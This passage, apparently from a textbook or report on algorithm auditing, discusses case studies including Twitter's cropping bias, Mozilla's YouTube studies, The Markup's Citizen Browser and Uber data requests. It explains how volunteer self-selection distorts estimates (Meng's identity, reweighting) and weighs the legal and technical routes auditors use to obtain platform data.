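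It is hard to say which column shows the real size of the bias. Prabhu and colleagues warn that changing the shape, lighting or background of the pictures could "radically transform" the results, which makes it easy to produce whatever answer one wants. The user who ran 92 trials and this team drew faces from the same database but got opposite results on race. An auditor should therefore choose several layouts in advance, test them all and report every result. None of these audits sampled the pictures people actually posted on Twitter, which would have been necessary to estimate what users experienced.

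### The bias bounty

In July 2021 Twitter invited anyone to look for harms that its own audit of a model had not identified. It shared the model and code and offered cash prizes. Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021) set an entry period of about a week and asked entrants to build their own assessments.

The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student in Lausanne, altered faces to see what raised their scores, and found that the model scored faces higher if they looked slim, young and light-skinned. HotHardware's *Twitter Image Crop Algorithm Shows Racial, Age And Body Type Biases* reports that a higher score went with lighter skin in 37% of cases, a more feminine look in a quarter and a younger look in 18%.

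The runners-up found that the software sometimes cropped out people with grey hair or in wheelchairs (The Next Web, 2021). The third-placed entry showed that the software favoured Latin script over Arabic, and another entrant found that it favoured emoji with lighter skin. NBC's *Twitter’s racist algorithm is also ageist, ableist and Islamaphobic, researchers find* also mentions people in headscarves. Twitter's own audit had compared only Black and white men and women, so it could not have found any of these problems.

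The bounty was very productive as a search for harms but poor as a measurement. Entrants win by finding harms, so they have every reason to try many traits and submit the worst results. In the *Twitter Algorithmic Bias Report*, one entrant compared photographs of cheap and expensive household items across about 31 topics. The model favoured expensive washing detergent and everyday shoes, but cheap floors and wardrobes. Anyone who tests 31 topics at the usual 5% threshold should expect one or two to look biased by chance. To confirm any of these results, the entrant would have to repeat the test on new photographs.

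### Two participatory audits from 2025

In two more recent audits, the organisers chose the cases and members of the public or a community examined them. *All Eyes on the Ranker* describes three workshops with 21 people in total, chosen from 32 who responded to posters and emails at a university. Each workshop lasted two and a half hours, and each person received £40. Participants used a search engine that the researchers had built to search a copy of Wikipedia, and the researchers had picked the queries in advance.

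For the query "famous doctor", participants compared a simple keyword search with a neural model that reorders results by meaning. The neural model scored perfectly on a standard measure of how well a ranking puts relevant results at the top, but participants noticed that most of the doctors were men and many were European. They also worried about seeing mainly Western sources in search after search, a pattern that a score for a single query cannot measure.

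Participants were less good at catching deliberate manipulation. Helen Keaney's biography normally ranked 17th in a search for the painkiller Tylenol. The researchers moved it into the top five by adding the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to its title and summary. Participants accepted the results as genuine until the facilitators had prompted them several times to look more closely. The researchers think participants trusted the neural model because it had done well in the earlier tasks.

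For *Queering the Audits*, 16 queer people at an AI conference worked in four groups and had 30 minutes for the analysis. The organisers had written the four scenarios they analysed: a therapy chatbot for queer young people, a chatbot funded by personalised advertising, a system that removes sexual images, and the work of labelling hateful content to train such systems. Participants pointed out that a chatbot trained on therapists' transcripts could absorb old ideas of queerness as an illness. They also expected an image filter to remove pictures of drag performers regardless of context, and thought that queer workers who label hateful posts would suffer more from them. They traced harms in all four scenarios to how developers define the problem and collect the data.

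### Would experts have found the same?

Experts would probably have found much of what the workshops found. Before the search participants began, the facilitators showed them the lack of women and ethnic minorities in the results for "chemist", so the researchers already knew about this kind of skew and had taught participants to look for it. The neural model's perfect score does not show that experts would miss the skew, because the score measures relevance. Researchers measure fairness separately, and the copy of Wikipedia came from a competition on fair ranking.

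The organisers of the queer audit acknowledge that they did not compare it with an ordinary audit, so they cannot show that the community found harms that technical audits miss. They say the harms were consistent with patterns already documented in research. All the participants had backgrounds in AI, which makes it hard to separate what they knew as queer people from what they knew as professionals. The worksheets may also have steered the groups towards similar answers.

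The Twitter case is better evidence for letting users choose test cases, because professionals looked first and missed the problem. But a larger first check might well have caught the racial preference. The red-carpet crops are a stronger example, since Twitter's researchers knew about the complaint, tested it on their own sample and still found almost nothing. However, a second research team was needed to recognise the pattern in the users' pictures and measure it.

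In practice, the same person can also be both a user and an expert. Latanya Sweeney, a researcher whom Shen and colleagues mention, was doing an ordinary search when she found an advertisement linking her own name to an arrest record. She then carried out a well-known audit of Google's advertising. Neither workshop gave a community and an expert team the same system and the same amount of time, a comparison that would be needed to settle whether communities find more.

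### What volunteers tend to miss

Volunteers often copy whichever example has become famous. Li and colleagues note that other users quickly adopted the layout with two widely separated faces. Copying is useful when people change one thing at a time, as Arcieri did with the colours. It is much less useful for finding new problems, because tests that pair white and Black faces will not show how the algorithm treats someone in a wheelchair, however many people run them.

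Copied tests also add less evidence than the same number of independent tests. If every pair of test results has a correlation of ρ, then n tests provide about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. For example, 1,000 tests with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about 10 independent ones. Uploading the identical Obama and McConnell picture 1,000 times provides no more information than uploading it once, since the software always gives the same answer.

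Some harms are too small for any single user to detect. Twitter's audit found that its cropping algorithm favored white men over Black men in 52% of pairs. A person would need to test about 4,900 pairs of photographs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that from an even split. The users who reported racial bias in 2020 were right about its direction, but they could not have detected a bias that small from a handful of pictures. The gap was larger in the layout they were using, where about 250 pairs would have been enough.

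Such harms are even harder to see in ranking systems, because each user sees only their own feed. Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* describes a study in which Twitter compared its algorithmic timeline with a chronological one. In six of seven countries, the algorithm amplified tweets from right-wing politicians more than tweets from left-wing ones. Critics had suspected Twitter of political bias for years, but establishing it required comparing many accounts, using data that Twitter held.

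## Recruiting participants and judging what the sample can show

Some harms show up only when an auditor pools records from many users, and the result then depends on which users supply them. Auditors can rarely compel anyone to take part, so participants usually select themselves. This self-selection distorts the result whenever their reasons for joining are related to what the auditor is measuring. A driver who suspects an app of underpaying him has more reason to share his pay records than a satisfied driver, so volunteered records may make pay look lower than it is. Self-selection can also hide a harm, because the people a system treats worst may already have left the platform or may be too wary to install research software.

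A larger sample reduces random error, which comes from chance differences in who is selected, but it doesn't make volunteers any more like the people who don't take part. Collecting more complaints from social media has the same limitation.

### Meng's identity

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, breaks the error of a sample average into three parts:

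error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

The error is the average among participants minus the average in the whole population. N is the population size and n is the number of participants. σ is the standard deviation of the measured quantity across the population, a measure of how much people differ. For a harm that affects a proportion p of people, σ is √(p(1 − p)). ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between the measured quantity and participation, which is coded as 1 for people who take part and 0 for those who don't. If people with higher values are more likely to join, ρ is positive and the sample average is too high.

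The formula follows from algebra. R is 1 for people who take part and 0 for everyone else, and G is the measured quantity. The participants' average is the population average of R × G divided by the population average of R, which is n/N. Subtracting the population average of G leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by n/N. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √((n/N)(1 − n/N)). Dividing that by n/N gives the square root in the formula. The derivation doesn't assume random sampling, so the formula holds for any sample if the recorded values are correct, but faulty submissions add errors of their own.

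Suppose a platform has 10 million users, a harm affects 10% of them, and 20,000 people volunteer for an audit. Suppose also that ρ is 0.005, which looks negligible. The square root is √499, or 22.34, and σ is √(0.1 × 0.9), or 0.3. The error is 0.005 × 22.34 × 0.3, or about 3.4 percentage points, so the audit would estimate that 13.4% of users are affected. A random sample of only about 80 people would typically have an error of the same size, since √(0.09/80) is also about 0.034.

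The auditor would probably not notice the error. The usual margin of error assumes random sampling, and for 20,000 people it is about half a percentage point either way. The auditor would report a range of roughly 12.9% to 13.8%, which looks precise but doesn't contain the true figure. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

To produce the tiny correlation, about 27 in every 10,000 harmed users would have to volunteer, compared with 19 in every 10,000 other users. Harmed users would then be about 40% more likely to join, which is easy to believe of an audit that asks for help in exposing a harm. The correlation is small only because so few people in either group take part.

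If the auditor advertises more widely and attracts 200,000 volunteers, but harmed users are still 40% more likely to join, the estimate stays at 13.4% because the mix of volunteers is the same. In the formula, ρ rises to about 0.016, which cancels the benefit of the larger n. The apparent margin of error shrinks to about 0.15 points, so the estimate looks more precise even though its error hasn't changed.

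For a given ρ, the value of a volunteer sample depends on the share of the population that takes part, not on the number of people. Binns and colleagues' audit of Uber included 258 of about 100,000 drivers. If ρ were also 0.005 in that audit, those drivers would be as informative as about 103 randomly chosen ones, and more informative than the 20,000 volunteers in the example.

A correlation of this size is realistic. Meng compared a large online survey taken before the 2016 US presidential election with the vote, and estimated ρ at about −0.005 for Donald Trump's supporters, who were slightly less likely to take part or to say how they would vote. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400.

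Meng could calculate ρ only because the election result showed how people actually voted. An auditor cannot estimate ρ from the sample alone, because it includes no non-participants to compare with the participants.

### Vaccination surveys in the United States

In the first half of 2021, three surveys asked American adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine, while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published official counts of people vaccinated. A survey run through Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week, the Census Bureau's Household Pulse collected about 75,000 every two weeks, and a panel run by the polling firm Ipsos for the news site Axios collected about 1,000 in each round.

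The Facebook survey estimated uptake at 70% by the end of May, when the CDC's figure was 53%, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021). The Census Bureau's survey was 14 points too high. The small panel was about 4 points out in mid-May, and its margin of error included the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues used Meng's identity to calculate that in April an estimate from a week's 250,000 Facebook responses was less accurate than one from 10 random responses. The official counts had errors too, but even if they were off by 5%, the Facebook survey would have been at least 14 points too high in May.

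Both big surveys invited people at random. Facebook drew from its active users, and the Census Bureau drew from households for which it had a mobile number or email address. People then decided whether to answer. Ipsos had recruited its panel by post from a list of home addresses, and it gave tablets and internet access to members who had no internet at home. That effort seems to have helped more than the hundreds of thousands of extra responses in the big surveys.

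The Facebook survey was meant to compare places, times and groups, and its team had said that readers should treat the overall level with caution. Auditors often defend volunteer data in the same way, assuming that its bias is constant and so cancels out of comparisons. The survey's error, however, grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so it also exaggerated how fast uptake was rising. In March, its ranking of the states had a correlation of only 0.31 with the official ranking, although this improved to 0.78 in May.

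### RegretsReporter in 2021

Audits of recommendation systems have recruited both open volunteers and a paid panel. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox web browser, chose open volunteers for RegretsReporter, a browser extension that let anyone report a YouTube video they regretted watching. Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021) covers July 2020 to May 2021. In that time 37,380 people in 190 countries installed the extension, but only 1,662 of them, about 4%, sent reports, for a total of 3,362. The extension also counted the videos each participant watched, even if they never sent a report, which allowed Mozilla to calculate rates.

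Participants selected themselves twice, first by installing an extension whose name made its purpose clear and then by choosing which videos to report. Many also lost interest without uninstalling it. Mozilla stopped counting a participant's viewing after 56 days without a report, because 91% of the people who reported anything had done so within 56 days of installing. Some rule of this kind is sensible, but it raises the reporting rate because it removes viewing that led to no reports and keeps all the reports. Mozilla's other exclusion lowered the rate by removing two people who had sent 231 and 109 reports, when the next most active participant had sent 65.

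Participants reported 13.9 of every 10,000 videos they reached through recommendations and 9.6 of every 10,000 they found by searching. Mozilla describes the rate for recommendations as 40% higher, though the printed figures give 45%. Recommended videos accounted for 71% of all reports. The reporting rate was 17.5 per 10,000 in countries where English is not the main language and 11.0 where it is. Of the recommended videos that participants reported, 189 had since disappeared from YouTube.

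YouTube questioned the definition of "regrettable" and said it could not check the results because Mozilla had not shared the full data, according to The Next Web's *YouTube recommends videos that violate the platform's own policies, study finds* (2021). It also said that recommendations led to "significantly below 1%" of the views of borderline content, which is content that comes close to breaking its rules. It probably meant that such videos make up less than 1% of the views that come from recommendations. If so, its claim is consistent with the rate of 13.9 in 10,000, which is 0.14%.

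Mozilla deliberately defined "regret" loosely so that participants could decide what counted as a bad experience, but this makes the results easy to misread. Research assistants checked about a third of the reports against YouTube's guidelines and estimated that only 12% of reported videos should not be on the site or in its recommendations. Because most of the regretted videos did not break the rules, Mozilla's concept of regret gets little support from a comparison with YouTube's published estimate that about 17 in 10,000 views are of rule-breaking videos. Mozilla treats the comparison as some support because its own rates are no higher.

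Mozilla later described a dataset with information about the unwanted videos from this study and its next one. This partly answers YouTube, but anyone checking the rates would also need the number of videos watched.

### Which of the 2021 findings survive

The finding that YouTube recommended videos that broke its own rules holds however unusual the volunteers were, because YouTube later removed some of those videos for that reason. The figure of 189 is less certain, because uploaders can delete their own videos and YouTube gave no reason for the removal in nearly 40% of the cases Mozilla analysed.

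The finding that 71% of regrets came from recommended videos shows very little by itself. Mozilla also cites YouTube's statement that recommendations drive about 70% of the time people spend watching, so recommended videos would account for roughly 70% of the regrets even if they were no worse than any others. This is only a rough comparison, because watching time is not the same as the number of videos.

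The comparison with searching is better evidence, because the same pool of volunteers watched both recommended videos and videos they had searched for. It is valid as a description of what they reported. However, people may be quicker to report a video that YouTube recommended than one they searched for, especially when they know that the project is investigating recommendations. The gap could mean that the recommended videos were worse, that volunteers were less tolerant of them, or both.

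The language result is the least secure of the main findings. It compares different volunteers in different countries, who may have joined for different reasons and may differ in how readily they complain. Mozilla acknowledges that cultural differences could explain the result. The confidence intervals are far apart, at 16.8 to 18.3 and 10.4 to 11.7, but they account only for chance. The vaccination surveys also had narrow intervals but ranked the states badly.

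### The 2022 experiment

Mozilla then used the same kind of volunteers in a much stronger design. Between December 2021 and June 2022, participants tested whether YouTube's controls stop unwanted recommendations, according to Thoughtworks, the consultancy that analysed the data. Mozilla collected 567,880,195 recommended videos from 22,722 people.

The extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. Mozilla randomly assigned each participant to one of five groups. Pressing the button sent YouTube a different kind of feedback in each of four groups and no feedback in the control group. The researchers then measured how often YouTube recommended videos similar to one that the participant had rejected, which Mozilla calls the bad recommendation rate. Engadget reports that they found YouTube's feedback controls prevented less than half of unwanted recommendations.

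Volunteers chose to join this experiment but were randomly assigned to groups, so if one group received fewer unwanted videos than another, the feedback was very probably the cause. Vecchione and colleagues describe audits that collect volunteers' own records as lacking experimental control, which is true of the 2021 study but not of this one. But random assignment cannot show that the feedback controls would work equally well for everyone, and the researchers said that their volunteers were not a representative sample of YouTube's users.

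YouTube's main objection to the measure was that the controls apply to a particular video or channel, not a whole topic, according to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*. A spokeswoman quoted in the Washington Examiner's *YouTube 'dislike' button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds* added that filtering out whole topics or viewpoints could create echo chambers. If the controls work as YouTube says, Mozilla was partly testing them on something they were never built to do. The experiment still shows that the controls do little to help these users avoid similar videos, which is probably what many people want when they press the button.

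Tubefilter (2022) raises a different concern, that criticism of Google's YouTube might serve Mozilla's business because Firefox competes with Google's Chrome browser. Mozilla also discloses that Google is the default search engine in Firefox in many regions, which gives it an interest in not criticizing Google. Neither interest changes what the random assignment can show.

### Citizen Browser

The Markup tried to limit self-selection by controlling whom it invited. For Citizen Browser's study of Facebook, a survey firm approached a nationally representative sample of American adults and paid those who took part. Participants had to be active on Facebook and use a desktop or laptop computer with Chrome installed. The Markup's *How We Built a Facebook Inspector* (2021) reports that about 95% of the people approached did not join, many because they were reluctant to install the software or worried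 about privacy. The panel was therefore limited to people who were willing and able to take part, even though the invitations went to a representative sample.

In December 2020, about 28% of The Markup's panelists had voted for Trump, or 31% of those who voted, although he won 47% of the vote. Hispanic people made up 5.6% of the panel but 16.4% of the population. Only 16% of panelists had no education beyond high school, compared with 38% nationally. The Markup links the shortage of Trump voters to distrust of surveys among conservatives. It also notes that requiring a computer excluded people who go online only by phone, a group in which Black and Hispanic households are overrepresented.

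The Markup kept its panel at around 1,000 by replacing people who dropped out. Elsewhere it mentions more than 2,200 panelists, and Digiday's *The Markup and Mozilla will track Facebook tracking its (opted-in) users* gives a total of over 3,500 sign-ups, which suggests considerable turnover. If the replacements differ from the people who left, a change in the results may come from the panel rather than from Facebook.

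Citizen Browser had a clear advantage over RegretsReporter because panelists didn't have to notice a problem and decide to report it. Once they had signed in, the software automatically captured their news feed and the groups suggested to them one to three times a day. Self-selection therefore affected only who joined and who stayed.

Facebook does not seem to have objected publicly to the make-up of the panel, so the most serious objections are The Markup's own. But Digiday reports that Facebook changed its code, which made data collection difficult for a time.

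One of the project's main findings was that Facebook kept recommending political groups to users after promising to stop. The promise was general, so recorded recommendations to a few panelists are enough to show that Facebook had not fully kept it, even if the panel was unrepresentative. The Markup would need a representative panel only if it wanted to estimate how many Americans had received such recommendations.

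In January 2021 The Markup also reported that very few news stories about the Capitol riot had reached both Trump voters and Biden voters on the panel. This is harder to interpret, because less popular stories can seem to divide along party lines even if Facebook treats everyone alike. A panel of 1,000 with the December make-up has about 285 Trump voters and 608 Biden voters. If Facebook showed each story to 1 user in 1,000, regardless of their politics, only about 19% of the stories that reached any of these voters would reach both groups. An auditor can check for this effect by splitting the panel at random into two groups of the same sizes as the voter groups and counting how many stories they share.

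The Markup published comparisons between the Facebook feeds of women and men, Biden and Trump voters, and millennials and baby boomers. Its *How We Built a Facebook Feed Viewer* (2021) included a warning about how much these comparisons could prove. The Markup says it cannot determine why Facebook showed anyone a particular item. Even a real difference between the feeds would not show that Facebook's algorithm caused it, because people also have different friends and follow different pages.

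### Reweighting the Uber drivers

If an auditor knows how participants differ from the population, reweighting can correct for some of the difference. Each group gets a weight equal to its share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Binns and colleagues report the ages of their 258 drivers alongside figures from London's transport regulator, but did not reweight their results.

| Age | Drivers in the audit | Regulator's figures | Weight |
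|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 23% | 6% | 0.26 |
| 30–39 | 35% | 26% | 0.74 |
| 40–49 | 28% | 36% | 1.29 |
| 50 and over | 14% | 32% | 2.29 |

As an invented example, suppose the four groups earned £18, £17, £16 and £15 an hour, from youngest to oldest. The plain average for the sample would be £16.67. Reweighting would lower it to £16.06, because older drivers would count for more.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. About 36 drivers aged 50 and over now determine 32% of the result, so the estimate depends more on which older drivers happened to join. Researchers usually express this loss of precision by dividing the sample size by 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. Here CV² is about 0.40, so the 258 drivers give about as much precision as 184 equally weighted drivers would (258/1.40), and the margin of error is about 18% wider.

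The result also depends on the benchmark. The regulator's figures cover all private-hire drivers, not only Uber's, and show that 32% of them are under 40, compared with 58% of the sample. Binns and colleagues also cite a 2019 study, co-authored by an Uber employee with access to company records, in which 52% of drivers were under 40. Weighting only those two age groups to match that study would change little, reducing the effective sample size from 258 drivers to about 254. The company's records are closer to the right population but older. An auditor in this position should report the result under both benchmarks.

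Binns and colleagues acknowledge that drivers who sign up for help getting their data may be more likely than others to have had problems with Uber, and neither benchmark corrects for this. Giving more weight to older volunteers doesn't remove the bias, because they may differ from older drivers who didn't join. If volunteers of every age earn £1 an hour less than other drivers of the same age, the reweighted average is still £1 too low.

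The audit used records that Uber supplied between October 2023 and December 2024, after dynamic pricing began, so some drivers may have asked for their data because their pay had fallen. Comparing each driver's pay with their own earlier pay removes fixed differences between drivers, but not the bias this would cause.

The vaccination surveys also show that large errors can remain after reweighting. The Facebook survey didn't adjust for education or race, and even after weighting, people without a college degree were underrepresented by nearly 20 percentage points. The Census Bureau adjusted for both and still overestimated uptake by more than 10 points. Bradley and colleagues suggest that political views may have contributed to the errors, since those views are linked both to vaccination and to answering surveys.

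Meng's identity shows that reweighting can increase the error. The weighted version replaces √((N − n)/n) with a larger number that grows as the weights become more uneven, so reweighting reduces the error only if it lowers ρ by enough to compensate. Weighting by age helps if age affects both pay and joining. If age affects only joining, weighting by it reduces precision without reducing bias.

### What an auditor can claim from each kind of sample

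An auditor who relies only on volunteers can claim that a behaviour occurs, that it has affected at least a certain number of people, and, if participants were randomly assigned, that a change had some effect among them. A rate measured among volunteers describes only those volunteers. To extend it to everyone, the auditor has to state how much non-participants would need to differ from the volunteers for the conclusion to fail.

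For a yes-or-no outcome, if affected people are k times as likely to join as others, the odds of being affected are k times as high among volunteers as in the population. Among the Uber drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after dynamic pricing and 21 earned more, which gives odds of about 4.4 to 1. Leaving chance aside, drivers whose pay fell would have to be at least 4.4 times as likely to join for the claim that most drivers earned less to be false. That is a big difference, though not impossible for a group that campaigns on pay. The 82% share is much more sensitive to differences in who joins. If drivers whose pay fell were only twice as likely to join, the true share would be about 69%.

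A reweighted volunteer sample supports an estimate for the population only if, within each group used for the weights, people who joined resemble people who did not. The auditor should state this assumption next to the estimate. Asking participants why they joined can reveal signs that it is false. If drivers who joined because of a complaint have much lower pay than drivers of the same age who joined out of curiosity, grievance is probably affecting the estimate. Similar pay in the two groups is reassuring but does not prove the assumption, because the curious drivers also volunteered.

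An auditor can report a panel's rates with an ordinary margin of error if the organisers invited people at random and most accepted, or if the panel has matched known figures that they did not use for weighting, as the Ipsos panel did on vaccination. Citizen Browser recruited a panel, but 95% of those approached dropped out, so its rates deserve about as much trust as those of a reweighted volunteer sample. Small numbers also make a panel's rates less precise. Even if Citizen Browser's roughly 285 Trump voters had been a perfect random sample, a percentage measured among them could be off by 6 points either way, and one measured among its roughly 56 Hispanic members by 13. An auditor who needs a rate for a small group has to recruit more of that group from the start, and will usually gain more accuracy by persuading reluctant people to join than by signing up thousands more who were already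 keen.

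## Getting access to the data

Even with willing participants, an auditor needs reliable records of how the system treated them. The company running the system usually has the best records and little reason to share them. Auditors therefore observe the system from outside, ask users for any records they have, or use a legal right to make the company hand some over.

The usual classification of these approaches began with *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014), which lists five designs. In a code audit, researchers read the algorithm itself. In a noninvasive user audit, people describe or share their normal use of a platform. In a scraping audit, researchers send automated queries to a platform and collect its responses. A sock puppet audit uses programs that pose as users. A crowdsourced or collaborative audit uses real people, hired or volunteer, to run tests that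 researchers have designed.

In 1984 US regulators required airline reservation systems to disclose how they ranked flights, because American Airlines had used its system to put its own flights first. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that reading a modern algorithm's code would reveal much, even if companies allowed it, because what the algorithm does depends heavily on the data it processes. Reddit published most of its ranking code, and expert programmers still disagreed in public about what one part of it did.

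Auditors have since added routes that rely on data protection law and platform regulation. These are the main ones now:

| Route | Who can use it | What it reveals | What it misses | How a company can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping | Anyone who can program | Public pages and results, in bulk | Personalised results; the cause of a difference | Blocking requests, changing its terms, suing |
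| Sock puppet accounts | Mostly technical teams | The effect of changing one trait | The long, messy histories of real users | Detecting and deleting the accounts |
| Browser extensions | A technical team with volunteers | What real users saw | Phone apps | Changing the page code, disabling accounts |
| Screenshots | Anyone | What a user saw, including in phone apps | Whatever the user did not capture | Removing the information from the screen |
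| Data donation (files users download from their accounts) | Users of services with a download tool | A user's own history | Fields the company leaves out | Changing or shrinking the file |
| Subject access requests | Individuals, about themselves | Records from internal systems | Other people's data; usually the algorithm | Delay, incomplete replies, changed fields |
| Official access | Researchers who meet set conditions | Data on many users, some of it non-public | Anything outside the approved request | Rejecting or obstructing requests |

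Companies can block even the simplest ways of collecting data. A screenshot of an Uber driver's weekly report would once have shown passengers' fares, but Uber removed the fares from the reports and later banned drivers from asking passengers what they had paid.

### Scraping and the threat of legal action

Scraping suits questions about what a platform makes public. A journalist at *The Atlantic* found 76,897 narrowly defined film genres by working through Netflix's page addresses. Netflix did not seem to object, but companies are less tolerant of audits that might embarrass them.

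In the United States, the main worry in 2014 was the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime. A website operator could argue that anyone who broke its terms of service was unauthorised. One of Sandvig's co-authors had received legal advice that scraping was almost certainly illegal. Hiring people to use a site for an audit appeared to be lawful, even though using a program to imitate them did not. This was a large part of why Sandvig and colleagues considered crowdsourced audits the most promising design.

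Sandvig went on to challenge the law in court. In March 2020 a US court ruled that creating fictitious accounts on employment sites to look for discrimination is not a crime, even if it breaks the sites' terms (Urman, Smirnov and Lasser, 2024, *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing*). Sandvig considers the ruling too narrow, because a company can still threaten to sue, and researchers may be unable to afford a case they would eventually win.

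Terms of service also change. TikTok's allowed non-commercial scraping in 2021 but prohibited all automated collection by the end of 2022. Urman and colleagues argue that a company loses nothing by prohibiting too much. One large platform told researchers that it did not object to their scraping but kept the ban to deter competitors. Another agreed to a request, but its legal department then advised against giving the researchers confirmation they could show to a journal.

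Relying on informal permission of this kind is riskier for some auditors than for others. Tenured professors can usually count on their university's lawyers, but a junior researcher may have a temporary contract or a visa at stake, and a volunteer group may have no lawyer.

### Sock puppets compared with real users

An auditor using sock puppets can create two accounts that differ only in one trait, such as age, and compare what they receive. The auditor can also give the accounts traits that volunteers may not want to reveal, such as poverty or HIV status. But the service may not treat a new account with an invented history the same way as a person who has used it for ten years. Studying real users avoids this problem, but then the auditor cannot vary one trait at a time.

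For *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2013), Hannak, Sapiezynski and colleagues collected Google results from 200 people recruited through Mechanical Turk and ran the same searches from blank control accounts. Identical control accounts sometimes received different results too, so the researchers subtracted that background variation. On average, 11.7% of the real users' results differed because of personalisation.

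To find the cause, the team then built fake accounts that differed in one respect at a time, such as age, gender, search history or location. Only being logged in to a Google account and the location suggested by the user's IP address had a measurable effect.

The study used real users to measure how much Google personalised its results, and fake accounts to find what could cause the personalisation. It found no effect from search history, possibly because Google made little use of it or because the invented histories were too thin to matter. The figures are more than a decade old, so they are weak evidence of how Google works today.

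One compromise is to give the fake accounts real histories. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024), Hosseinmardi and colleagues had programs replay what real people had watched. Some programs then continued with the person's actual choices, while others followed only YouTube's recommendations. On average, following the recommendations led to less partisan viewing than people's own choices did. This method keeps much of the control that fake accounts give an auditor, but the auditor still has to obtain viewing records from real people.

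Sock puppets have mostly been a tool for researchers, but Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Why am I seeing this*, tried to give them to ordinary users. Their system uses a language model to generate several versions of a person, each with a weekly schedule and browsing history, that differ mainly in one trait, such as income. The user sees which advertisements websites show to each version. In a study with 15 people, participants could test their own theories about why they saw certain advertisements.

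Using invented people with generated browsing histories lets users choose the question without handing over their own data. But expert reviewers found some stereotyping in the invented people, and a language model also classifies each advertisement by the age or income group it is aimed at. If the model associates poverty with looking for discounts, it may build that into the browsing history and then count a discount advertisement as evidence of targeting by income. An auditor could check for this by asking people to rate a sample of the advertisements without telling them which profile received each one.

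### Facebook's actions against two projects in 2021

Browser extensions avoid invented behaviour because they record what real users see. But a user's screen also shows other people's material, and Facebook used this as an argument against two projects in 2021.

The Ad Observatory at New York University, led by Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, studied political advertising. Volunteers installed an extension that copied the advertisements Facebook showed them and Facebook's explanations of why they were seeing each one. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, which also cut off their access to Facebook's tools for studying advertisements.

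Facebook said the extension collected names and profile links of people who had neither installed it nor agreed to the collection. It also said it was acting in line with the privacy programme required by its settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Facebook had reason to be careful, because the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had earlier obtained data on millions of people through an app that only a small fraction of them had used.

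The researchers replied that the people Facebook was referring to were advertisers, whose names already appeared on their advertisements. Mozilla had reviewed the extension's code and reported that it did not collect personal posts or information about users' friends. The FTC's acting head of consumer protection, Samuel Levine, wrote to Facebook that the settlement did not bar exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, so the settlement had left Facebook a choice. Facebook could still say that the project had broken its terms, but its privacy argument looks weak because the extension collected advertisements.

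AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin, faced objections that were harder to rebut because it studied ordinary Instagram posts. About 1,500 volunteers installed its browser extension, which recorded posts from their feeds. In May 2021 Facebook, which owns Instagram, told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke its ban on automated data collection. Facebook also said the project violated European data protection law, because the feeds contained posts by people who had not consented.

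AlgorithmWatch answered that volunteers were sharing only what Instagram had shown them, and that its published code deleted other users' data as soon as that data reached the server. It still ended the project in July, saying that it could not risk a lawsuit against a company of Facebook's size. Urman and colleagues describe this as pressure through threats of legal action. Facebook denied threatening to sue, and no court ruled on either side's argument.

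Both projects would have been easier to defend if the extension had removed other people's details on the volunteer's computer before sending anything. But this would still have violated a ban on all automated collection.

### Subject access requests and the Uber files

A subject access request avoids terms-of-service restrictions because the law requires the company to provide the data. In the EU, this requirement comes from Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the UK has kept the same rule. Companies normally have a month to reply. Article 20 covers a smaller set of data, which the company must provide in a machine-readable format.

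In the Uber audit, drivers signed an affidavit that let Worker Info Exchange request their data and receive the replies on their behalf. Getting complete replies often took complaints to regulators and help from lawyers. Binns and colleagues typically found 40 to 45 files per driver, about 35 of them tables from different parts of Uber's internal systems. They worked out what the fields meant from Uber's guidance document, the drivers' weekly earnings reports, and conversations with drivers and organisers.

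The files listed passengers' fares in one table and drivers' payments in another, with no trip identifier to link them, so the researchers had to match them by time. If they had matched a £40 fare with the payment for a £10 trip, Uber would have appeared to keep a very large share. Mistakes like that would also have produced the kind of wide variation in Uber's share that the audit reported.

The older records provide some evidence that the matching was sound. Before February 2022, the files listed Uber's commission as a separate charge at the same time as the trip, and it always came to the correct rate. A £20 fare at the 25% rate, for example, would come with a £5 charge. Poor matching would have made these older shares vary too. The check is imperfect because the later calculation matched fares with drivers' pay instead of commission charges.

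In February 2022 the "original fare" field apparently stopped showing what the passenger had paid, and the commission charges disappeared. Uber was changing its payment arrangements after the Supreme Court ruling, so this may not have been an attempt to obstruct auditors. From February 2023 the field seemed to show the passenger's fare again, and drivers and customers confirmed this. An auditor who relied on the field's name would have combined two different quantities without noticing. Anyone using such files should therefore check each important field against an independent record, such as a receipt, for every year covered.

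The files also create a privacy risk, since some cover almost a decade of a driver's work. Worker Info Exchange processed the raw data on a dedicated laptop in its office that only one senior member of staff could use. The researchers received a version without names or email addresses, and with scrambled driver numbers that only the drivers or Worker Info Exchange could trace back to a person.

### OpenSCHUFA

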